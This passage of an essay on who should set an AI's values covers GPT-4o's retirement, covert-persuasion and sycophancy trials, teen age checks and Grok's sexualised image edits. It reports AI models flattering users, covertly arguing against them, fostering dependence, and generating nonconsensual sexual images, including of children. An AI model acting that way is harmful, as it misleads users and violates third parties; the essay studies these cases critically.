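In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave and gives their complaints time to work. Exit and voice can reinforce each other, because a firm listens more closely to customers who might go elsewhere. Exit can also weaken voice if the people who care most about quality leave first.

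GPT-4o's users could cancel their subscriptions and switch to Google's Gemini or another rival. Microsoft and some other companies also sold access to GPT-4o, and people with some technical skill could reach it through OpenAI's service for developers. But four days after the February retirement, OpenAI removed the version used in ChatGPT from that service. The newest version left there dated from November 2024, and OpenAI could withdraw that too.

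For some users, no other model could replace GPT-4o, even one that worked equally well. One had named a companion Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Lai argues that people who understood their companion as bound to the platform could not imagine moving it elsewhere, so they could only complain. Only 2% of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives, which seems to support this, but the posts can't show how many people left, because anyone who had happily switched to Gemini had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o.

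Protests over GPT-4o succeeded in August 2025 but failed in February 2026, even though posting peaked around the final retirement. The most likely explanation is that the protesters' threat to leave had become weaker. In August, OpenAI had taken the model away from many users on the same day. By February, most had moved to newer models, and OpenAI could lose the rest without much harm to its business. The protests still had some lasting influence. OpenAI said that feedback about GPT-4o had shaped later models, which let users choose a friendly style and adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of replies, though OpenAI can withdraw those settings too.

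A republican would distinguish this kind of influence from control. OpenAI restored GPT-4o because it found the complaints persuasive or feared losing customers, but nothing obliged it to. Some of the posts Lai reproduces fit Pettit's description of dependence fairly well. One user thanked OpenAI for giving the model back, and another offered to forgive the company "if you keep 4o forever". Customers of ordinary firms also write thank-you notes, but they seldom have to plead for continued access to something they pay for.

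*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If this happened with GPT-4o, some of the protest against retiring it came from attachment that the product had encouraged. That may weaken the protesters' case for keeping the model, but it also strengthens the argument against letting one company control something people have become so attached to.

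### Competition, ownership and law

Defenders of the market can reply that competition already checks a company's power. Pettit allows that a person who can easily change employers may escape domination, and the same should be true of customers. OpenAI's quick restoration of GPT-4o is some evidence for this reply. Competition also helps with adult mode, since adults who want an erotic chatbot can buy one from a smaller company without OpenAI's permission.

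Competition works less well for people whose wishes are unusual or whose preferred product has no close substitute. The users who still chose GPT-4o in January 2026 were too few to make OpenAI keep it, and they lost whatever they had learned about getting good results from it. A rival can offer them better settings, but it can change its terms too. Competition may force companies to treat customers well on average without giving any particular customer security. If lawsuits push every large company towards the same restrictions, customers may also have little to gain by leaving.

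Owning an open-weight model gives users much better security against a company withdrawing it, as advocates of uncensored models point out. This would have solved the problem for GPT-4o's users, but OpenAI hadn't released the weights, and users can own only the models that companies choose to release. Owners also have to maintain the model themselves, and it stays the same while others improve. Someone attached to GPT-4o may want it to stay the same, but many people couldn't run the model themselves.

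Law comes closest to Pettit's own remedy. It could turn a permission into a right by requiring companies to give notice, let users take their data elsewhere or keep a model available. At present, OpenAI largely decides what notice to give, as its release notes, help page on retired models and *Deprecations* page show.

| What OpenAI retired | Who used it | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | ChatGPT users | None |
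| GPT-4o, February 2026 | ChatGPT users | 15 days |
| GPT-4o in customers' own versions of ChatGPT, April 2026 | Businesses and educational institutions | About 9 weeks |
| GPT-4.5, June 2026 | Paying ChatGPT users | 30 days |
| o3, August 2026 | Paying ChatGPT users | 90 days |
| Older image models, December 2026 | Developers | 6 months |

Altman promised "plenty of notice", but ordinary users got 15 days and had no obvious way to hold him to anything longer. Businesses, schools and developers generally got more time, perhaps because they need it to rebuild their systems, or because OpenAI has more to lose by annoying them. OpenAI gave 90 days for o3, so a longer period for everyone seems practical.

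A legal minimum for notice would stop companies from cutting it short, but it would only delay the loss. The European Union's 2019 Digital Content Directive goes a little further by generally letting consumers end a contract without charge if a company changes a digital service in a way that makes it significantly worse for them. In Hirschman's terms, this protects exit, but it doesn't give anyone continued access to what they are leaving.

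A right to portability would let users take their conversations, instructions and saved memories to a competitor, which would make switching much easier, especially for people who use ChatGPT for work. But a new model could read every old conversation with Rui and still answer differently, because a model's manner comes from its trained parameters, which don't belong to the user.

Only a right to continued access would have given the protesters what they asked for. Maintaining every model for a dwindling number of users would be expensive. Such a right could also force a company to keep selling a model it had come to consider dangerous, and OpenAI might reasonably have considered GPT-4o's tendency to flatter people dangerous. A law could make exceptions for safety, but someone would have to decide when a model was unsafe enough to withdraw. If the company decided, it would regain much of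 its old power. If a regulator or court decided, the power would be subject to a public check, as Pettit wants, but the final authority would belong to the public instead of each user.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company can also change what a model argues without withdrawing anything. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by randomly dividing 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without telling them it was doing so. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

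Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The larger effect fits other research on AI in open debate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AIs shifted views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Velez and colleagues conclude that such experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through a political argument. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) similarly found little sign that AI campaigning changed votes in the 2026 American elections.

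This is reassuring about one danger. A company that tried to convert its users by slipping arguments into ordinary conversations might achieve very little. A republican should accept this as evidence about how much power the company has, since someone who tries and fails to control other people's opinions doesn't have much control over them.

But the result doesn't answer the objection that companies have unchecked power over what their models do. Suppose a landlord uses his keys to enter tenants' flats while they are out, and a study finds that he hardly ever moves anything. The tenants could still object that he can come in whenever he likes, and they would want a lock he couldn't open. Users likewise have reason to object if a company can secretly make their assistant argue against them, even if its arguments rarely change their minds.

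The experiment also tested only one use of that power, persuasion. It did not test a company's ability to retire a model, refuse a request or switch models mid-conversation, none of which requires persuasion. Tadepalli likewise sets aside the case of an AI that controls what a platform recommends. A small average effect can also matter at scale, because one percentage point of a hundred million users is a million people.

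### Who counts as an adult

Even if people had a secure right to set an AI's values, it would still be unclear who has that right. Mill limited his principle to adults and left the age of adulthood to the law. OpenAI also distinguishes adults from children, but it relies partly on its own estimates of users' ages. On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter limits for people aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically places users in this version if they give an age in that range or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

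The teen version changes several of the values at issue in adult mode and in the dispute over GPT-4o. "We want to treat teens like teens," an OpenAI vice president told AP (2026). According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, the model should not use romantic language, call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings. Teenagers and their parents can set hours when the chatbot is unavailable. Teenagers can also choose wallpapers, colours and voices, but they have very little say over the app's values.

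Most liberals would accept some restrictions of this kind, since teenagers are still developing the judgement that Mill wanted adults to exercise. It is less certain whether these restrictions work. The advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the product, found failures in five areas and called it an unacceptable risk, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that some of the safeguards OpenAI had promised did not work as described.

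Adults have a different reason for concern, because the system could misclassify them as teenagers. The error rate reported in March was 10%. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that the system is wrong about 10% of each age group. It would correctly place 90 teenagers in the teen version but also put 90 of the 900 adults there, so half the people in the teen version would be adults. The real proportions are probably different, and the system may have improved since March. But when adults greatly outnumber teenagers, even a fairly low error rate can affect a lot of adults.

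An adult whom OpenAI misclassifies as a minor loses authority over their AI because of a guess about their age. They may be able to correct the guess by proving their age, but that could mean giving the company documents they would rather keep private. The law also makes people wait until they are 18, but it uses a date of birth, which citizens can check and a court can confirm. If OpenAI wants its estimates to decide who may choose, it should at least tell people when it classifies them as minors and give them a simple way to appeal.

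In January 2026, OpenAI described age prediction as support for a version of ChatGPT that would give adults more choice and freedom. So far adults have got the age checks without adult mode, so some have fewer choices than before. There may still be good reason to use the checks to protect teenagers, but OpenAI can no longer justify them as something adults accept in exchange for more freedom, because it has postponed adult mode indefinitely.

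The journalist Mike Elgan has the opposite complaint. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026), he argues that the teen version proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features whenever it likes but chooses not to for adults. Pettit would be troubled by OpenAI having that power, however it used it. OpenAI could answer much of Elgan's complaint by letting adults turn the teen version's limits on and off themselves.

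## Personal advice trials and whether preferences are the user's own

User sovereignty requires the preferences behind a choice to be the user's own. Even if no company could take away an adult's right to set an AI's values, the adult might set them according to tastes that the AI had helped to form. Someone who has spent a year with an assistant that always agrees with them may come to want that kind of assistant, and it is then hard to say how much authority their approval gives the assistant. Economists argued over a similar condition long before chatbots existed, and recent trials supply some of the evidence they lacked.

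### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, challenged economists who defended ever-rising production by saying that people urgently want the goods. He argued that this defense works only if the wants begin with the people who have them. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, chamber pots or orange squash. It would make sense to find him the goods. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons".

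Galbraith thought that production creates wants in two ways. One person's new car makes the neighbour want one, and advertising creates wants directly. He called this the dependence effect, because wants depend on the process that satisfies them. A richer society might then be no better off than a poorer one, since it would have more goods but also more wants. He added that advertisers can sway only people who are far from real need, since a hungry man doesn't have to be told that he wants food.

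Hayek, the Austrian economist and critic of socialism, replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961) that the conclusion doesn't follow. Probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate, and we learn the rest from other people. Nobody could want novels before somebody wrote one, and Hayek didn't develop his taste for Jane Austen on his own, but this hardly shows that literature is unimportant. Schools deliberately teach children to enjoy it, and few people object.

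Hayek also denied that any producer can "determine" what particular consumers want. Each producer tries to, but so do its competitors, and people also copy their neighbours, so consumers still choose among many influences. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine people's wants.

Hayek was right that a want can come from someone else and still be one's own. But his argument about competing influences is weaker for chatbots than it was for advertising in 1961. An advertiser then sent one message to millions of people and couldn't hear their responses, whereas a chatbot talks to one person in private, often daily, and adapts its replies. Hayek thought that even consumers who heard from only one producer would soon follow the "much more powerful example" of other people, but a private chat includes no other people.

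### What makes a preference one's own

Relational autonomy is the view that relationships and social conditions form and sustain our capacity to govern ourselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes the legal theorist Jennifer Nedelsky, who asked in 1989 what enables people to be autonomous and concluded that "the answer is not isolation, but relationships", such as those with parents, teachers and friends. In a collection they edited in 2000, Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar set out feminist complaints against an older ideal of the autonomous person as a self-made man who needs nobody. They wanted to revise the idea of autonomy rather than discard it, partly because it helps explain what oppression does to people.

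These philosophers agree with Hayek that outside influences shape everyone's wants, but think some ways of acquiring a want make it less one's own. In Jon Elster's example, a fox who can't reach some grapes unconsciously decides he doesn't want them. Martha Nussbaum describes an Indian woman, Vasanti, who thought her husband's violence was bad but part of a woman's lot.

John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own if they would not feel alienated from it after thinking about how they came to have it. Hayek's example of a taste for novels passes this test, since a reader who remembers the teacher who gave her Austen will probably be grateful. To apply the test to an AI, users would need to know how it had influenced them, and few do. Other philosophers add conditions, such as self-respect or a wide enough range of options.

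Paul Benson objected that the test is too easy to pass. He described a successful 18-year-old student who feels bad about her looks and spends a lot of time and money on them. She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so thoroughly that she might not have resisted them even if she had seen where they came from. Someone whom an AI has flattered for months might also pass, because they now think the flattery is accurate.

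Theories of relational autonomy also differ in strength, as *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann, 2008) explains. On the weaker view, relationships help cause autonomy, much as good teaching helps cause numeracy. On the stronger view, they are part of what autonomy is, so two people with identical minds could differ in autonomy because one lives under worse conditions. Marina Oshana, for example, holds that a slave isn't autonomous, whatever his state of mind.

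Experiments can test the weak claim for AI. On that claim, a flattering chatbot harms its users' autonomy if it makes them worse at reflecting on their own conduct or damages the relationships that help them reflect. On the strong claim, a user's circumstances alone might rule out autonomy, even if an experiment found that the chatbot had not harmed the user's judgement.

### One conversation about a quarrel

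In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people ask a flattering AI for advice about a quarrel. They first compared advice from 11 models, including GPT-4o, with advice from humans, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. On posts from a Reddit forum where other members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

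The researchers then ran three experiments on 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI over eight turns. The flattering model in that experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

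| Experiment | Participants | Change in feeling "in the right" with flattery | Change in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with the tone of the reply varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply credited to a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The changes are relative to people who got the critical reply. The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, where flattery lowered willingness to repair the relationship by about 10%. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, about 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

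Whether the tone was warm or machine-like made no significant difference to these judgements, so a setting that only makes a chatbot less friendly probably won't help. Participants trusted the writer more when they thought it was a human, but flattery affected them just as much when they thought it was an AI.

The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral condition. The comparison AI disapproved of what the user had done, so criticism making people more contrite may explain part of the gap. In the live chats, nobody had judged who was at fault in the participants' own quarrels, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended after one conversation, not whether they made up with anyone. They considered neutral replies, but found that people often read them as agreement. If so, an AI can hardly give advice about a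 quarrel without influencing the user, and a company couldn't offer a setting that prevents this.

Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chats they were about 13% more willing to return to the flattering model with similar questions. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and flattery had more effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. This is a problem for user sovereignty even without a relational theory of autonomy, because Mill required consent to be undeceived. Users can choose an assistant that they know will take their side, but those who think they are getting an impartial opinion have chosen something other than what they received.

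### Five days of advice

The people in these experiments had one conversation each. Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you*, published in September 2026, instead followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each day had an assigned topic, such as setting boundaries. One group's chatbot had no background information about them, another's received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile drawn from a long survey about their lives.

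Personalization made little difference to most of the outcomes. Average scores for closeness to the chatbot were 4.22 with the survey, 4.18 with memory and 4.16 with neither. The groups didn't differ reliably in how much they regretted sharing information, or in how many impossible suggestions they accepted from the AI in a task about new uses for a household object. At first, participants with a personalized chatbot were less inclined to take its advice. The memory group showed this reluctance on the first day, before the chatbot had any memories to use, so the cause may have been the model's instructions to personalize.

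Several outcomes did change with repeated use, whichever chatbot people used. Over the five days, participants came to feel closer to their chatbot, found it more competent and became more inclined to follow its advice. By the end, they were more willing to say that it is acceptable to seek care or friendship from a chatbot, or to tell it intimate things.

The most worrying result is that participants ended the study more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Comfort with asking humans had fallen in the group without personalization and the group with memory. The survey group showed no similar fall for friends and experts, perhaps because a chatbot that recites a questionnaire is harder to mistake for a confidant. On the weak claim about relationships, becoming less comfortable asking humans for advice could gradually reduce autonomy, since friends are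 often the people who tell us that we owe someone an apology.

But the trial lasted only five days, and every group used a chatbot. Thinking hard about one's relationships every day, or answering the same questions repeatedly, might have produced some of these effects on its own. The results are decent evidence that memory and profiles matter less than many people assume, but weaker evidence about the effects of regular use.

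### Four weeks of company

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial that changed the AI's character directly. They found a pattern in a Llama model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user by joking, claiming feelings and experiences, and showing an interest in the user's life. They could make the model anything from cold (−1) to very friendly (+1) by subtracting or adding this pattern while it ran. They preferred this method to written instructions partly because participants would find it harder to undo through conversation.

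The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and had them chat for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional matters, and the other half politics. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

At the first session, people found the friendlier models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because users had come to find the friendlier models slightly less engaging and the colder ones more so. But over the month, users of the friendlier models reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and by the end of the month their intention to seek AI companionship in future was also about 6 points higher. A single conversation had no significant effect on that intention.

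Users did not rate the friendlier models as more helpful, and these models made no measurable difference to users' emotional health, loneliness or social connection. Giving a model access to past chats again had very little effect. People became most attached at a moderate friendliness setting of about +0.5, and the friendliest model put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.3, uncomfortably close to that peak.

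The researchers also classified each participant by whether liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month. About 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that can be an early sign of dependence. For every 23 people who used a friendlier model instead of a colder one, one more showed this pattern. Because everyone was put into one of four groups, small, random changes in ratings may have placed some people in this one. Much of the growth in sadness also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and sadness about a loss is not a disorder.

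This trial is close to an experimental test of the dependence effect, because using the product raised people's demand for it and researchers controlled the setting responsible. An increase of 6 points in 100 is far from *determining* what people want, so Hayek's main reply still holds. His example of literature fits less well, because people who acquire a taste for Austen usually enjoy her more as they read on, whereas the friendly AI became less engaging as users grew more attached to it. But users still liked it slightly better than the cold one at the end, so we can't say they wanted something they no longer enjoyed.

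### How much the user's approval is worth

A flattering AI can talk someone out of apologising to their sister, which affects one decision, but it can also leave them wanting more of the same AI. That preference is supposed to authorise the AI's values. If a company defends a flattering assistant by pointing out that long-standing users like it, the company is citing a preference that the assistant helped to produce.

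This reduces the authority of the user's approval without removing it. The influence in all three studies was modest, and people had many other sources of opinion. A preference counts for more as evidence if the user formed it before becoming attached, knows what the AI tends to do and has tried an alternative for long enough to get used to it. The last condition matters because first impressions favoured the friendly models by much more than later ones did. A company could offer each new user a few weeks with a reserved assistant and a few with a warm one, then ask which they want to keep.

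On Garnett's account in *The Autonomous Life*, people are autonomous to the extent that it is difficult for others to impose their will on them. We can then ask who controls the setting that encourages a fondness for a chatbot, and how hard it would be for them to use that control to serve themselves, without having to establish whether the fondness is authentic. This is close to Pettit's concern with unchecked power. The researchers controlled the setting in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, and the company controls it in a commercial product.

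### Friends, schools and lonely users

One objection is that the same argument would apply to friends, schools and advertisers, who also shape what we want. If their influence doesn't take away our authority over our own lives, it is unclear why an AI's should. A friend who always takes your side may be as bad for your marriage as a chatbot that does the same, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattery worked equally well when participants thought it came from a person.

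The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that a preference must be free of outside influence to be the user's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have, from an ideal of complete freedom from manipulation, which few if any people achieve. Authority over one's own affairs has to rest on basic autonomy, because hardly anyone would have that authority if it required the ideal. The trials give no reason to think that ordinary chatbot users lack basic autonomy.

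The objection doesn't show that every influence is equally acceptable. We already treat influences differently according to how they work. Advertisers in many countries have to label their ads, schools answer to parents and governments, and a friend who flatters us has to live with the results. Friends also flatter less than the models Cheng and colleagues tested, if the human advice in that study is a fair guide, and they can't advise everyone at once at any hour. These differences of degree justify fairly mild measures, such as making a company tell users that its assistant tends to agree with them.

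A more serious worry is paternalism, because someone may feel entitled to overrule a user's preferences if they aren't the user's own. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, raises this objection to the strong claim that good social conditions are part of autonomy. If they are, then oppressed people lack autonomy by definition, and they lose the protection against interference that autonomy is meant to provide. Khader mentions women who veil partly because they live on the income from a shrine, which appeals to visitors because of the women's visible purity. An outsider who "freed" them by closing the shrine would leave them worse off. Holroyd, in *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions*, likewise argues that no account that makes social relations part of autonomy can identify whom we should protect from paternalism.

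One objection to the strong claim is that, applied to AI, it would give people with few friends the least right to decide how their chatbot treats them, though they may have the most at stake. A third of the British adults in the four-week trial had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, and some of them presumably had nobody better to talk to at the time. For those people, using AI might have been a sensible choice among poor options.

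The weak claim avoids this, because someone can believe that friendships support autonomy and still think that friendless people have the right to run their own lives. The weak claim supports helping people judge for themselves, for example by making candid advice the default or by having the AI mention how the other person in a quarrel might see it. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's view. Users could turn these reminders off.

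The evidence gives only limited support to OpenAI's root rule against companionship that undermines human relationships. The DeepMind result about comfort with asking friends supports the rule, but the four-week trial found no harm to people's social lives. On that trial's figures, forcing everyone to use a colder model would restrict 23 people to keep one of them from showing an early sign of dependence. That may justify making the colder model the default, but it seems too small a benefit to justify overriding an adult who understands the risk. Evidence of serious harm over a year or more could change this.

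### Reflective values and who would judge them

Another response is for AI systems and institutions to follow people's lasting values instead of their passing preferences, as *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The paper argues that a record of someone's choices mixes their values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. For example, a person who puts work before family looks the same in such a record whether they are ambitious or afraid of their boss.

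Written principles do better, but Edelman and colleagues think they have too little structure. An AI instructed to "be helpful" still has to decide whether that includes answering a student's take-home exam. The researchers want "thick" models of value, which restrict what can count as a value and record how values relate to one another and why people hold them. For example, if a user says they want to live healthily, the AI would ask whether they care about enjoying physical activity or improving their medical test results.

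Their most developed example is a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, by Oliver Klingefjord and others. An AI interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and tries to get past slogans by asking what they would pay attention to when deciding. Participants then judge whether a person who moved from one of the resulting values to another would become wiser, and an algorithm uses these judgements to find the values that the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its results were fair, even if their own value wasn't among those considered wisest.

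For a single user, the first half of this method looks promising. It resembles following what PRISM participants wrote about their values rather than how they rated particular answers. It also addresses the main problem in the advice trials, since a person who enjoys hearing that they were right may, on reflection, care more about keeping their relationship with their sister.

In the second half, the group's judgement of what is wise determines the result for everyone, so this isn't user sovereignty. A user whose value is not chosen may think the process was fair, as people often do after an election, but they have not set the values of their own AI.

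Even in the first half, it matters who decides what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues compare their approach to a grammar, which limits how people express themselves without dictating what they say. But the rules also affect the content, because they filter out slogans and anything that is only a means to something else, such as getting rich. In the abortion interviews, some people began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", and after reflection spoke of trusted mentors and the girl's own relationship with her faith. They may have cared about these things all along, but someone who believes that abortion is wrong because God forbids it might reasonably complain that the interview had replaced God's command with a view about how to counsel the girl.

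There is also no obvious expert who could decide which values are really the user's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about whether people have an "authentic" or "true" self at all. If the AI decides, it gains a new way to influence users, and the trials suggest that users may mistake that influence for objectivity. Letting the company decide would give it back the authority that user sovereignty was meant to take away. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question how to tell whether an AI is giving someone genuine moral help or subtly manipulating them.

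The user has the best claim to be the judge, but their judgement is also in doubt. The risk is smaller if the AI only proposes a description of the user's values, in words they can read, correct or reject, and shows them what it would do differently as a result. It could also ask them to confirm the description some weeks later. If a user who once wrote "tell me when I'm wrong" now wants to delete the instruction, the AI could remind them why they wrote it and then do as they ask. Refusing would let the user's past self overrule their present self, a power over the user that Mill would not have allowed anyone else.

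Users could also show the description to someone who knew them before they had the assistant. A sister or an old friend may notice that a value described as lifelong is only six months old. They have their own biases, and the user can ignore what they say, but unlike the company, they don't gain anything when the user spends more time with its AI.

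## Grok's image editing and harm to people who are not users

User sovereignty assumes that the values a user sets for their AI affect mainly that user. This is roughly true when someone asks a chatbot for flattery, but false when they ask it to edit a photograph of a colleague to remove the colleague's clothes, however freely and carefully they made that choice. Around New Year 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made an enormous number of requests like this.

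### Eleven days on X

Users of Elon Musk's social network, X, could ask Grok's public account to alter a photograph of somebody else, and Grok would post the result publicly. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) gives "Put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as examples of these requests. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, traces the surge in interest to late December 2025. Interest jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Over nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

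Conger and colleagues estimated how many of these were sexual, as did the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives a smaller early count.

| Who counted | Images examined | Share judged sexual | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% (women only) | 1.8 million |
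| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | About 65% (men, women and children) | Just over 3 million |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000, published 5 January | 53% showed people in "minimal attire" | None given |

The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions. The Center counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, which would include Musk's bikini picture. None of the estimates measures consent, and some of the pictures presumably showed people who had asked for them. The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 such images. Because the sample contained so few, sampling error alone could make that estimate about a fifth too high or too low.

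Even the lowest total is very large compared with the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the biggest forums for fake sexual material, hosted at its peak in 2023, though a video takes more work than a picture. The totals also don't show how cruel some of Grok's images were. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Grok added a bikini to the corpse of a woman in an image, after an immigration agent had killed her in Minneapolis, and added a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor.

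### What xAI changed and who investigated

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image-making to people who paid for premium features. This greatly reduced the number of images, but X was now charging for the service its victims were complaining about. On 14 January, X barred everyone from asking Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for pictures of people in bikinis but still produced ones of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rule didn't cover Grok's own app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

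The problem continued for months. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok would still make sexualised images of people even when users told it the subjects had not consented.

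Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. The European Commission opened another on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). California and the UK Information Commissioner also began inquiries, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. Several countries banned Grok. By mid-October, Ofcom had narrowed its case to X's handling of illegal content and complaints, and had only just reached the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law.

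After Jess Asato, a British MP, publicly criticised Musk and Grok, users prompted Grok to make sexualised images of her. She says one video showed her being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault. She sued xAI in June for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she has since asked the court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" to prevent more images of her. Her lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the images possible.

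### The European ban

The EU's Digital Services Act can already require a platform such as X to manage the risks of a tool it builds in, but it doesn't cover separate apps that only undress people in images (Tech Policy Press, *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*). Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs who led Parliament's work on the new law, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a "lacuna".

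Lawmakers filled this gap through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package meant to simplify the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not ban nudifier apps. The Council, which represents member states, added a ban in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council and Parliament agreed on a version in May, and Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) ties their agreement to the outrage over Grok. The ban has applied since 2 December.

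The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) forbids anyone to market, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for purposes such as police investigations and safety testing.

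Providers, the companies that supply the systems, break the rule if they intend a system to make such material. They also break it if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material out of a general-purpose system without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which could include refusal training, output filters and a way to report abuse. This second condition matters more for Grok. Deployers, the businesses and organisations that use somebody else's system, break the rule only if they use it to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity, so a teenager who digitally undresses a classmate is subject to national criminal law instead.

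The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is *lower* (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A nudification start-up with €1 million in sales could therefore pay at most €70,000. That may not deter it much, so the ban's effect depends heavily on whether authorities take such apps off the market. National authorities enforce most of the ban, and the Commission handles systems built into very large platforms such as X. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

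The European ban would not cover many of the pictures that provoked it. The regulation's introductory notes exclude realistic images of partly undressed people that don't reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity. A picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini therefore falls outside the ban, although it counts in the Center's three million and breaks X's rule of 14 January.

### The person in the picture

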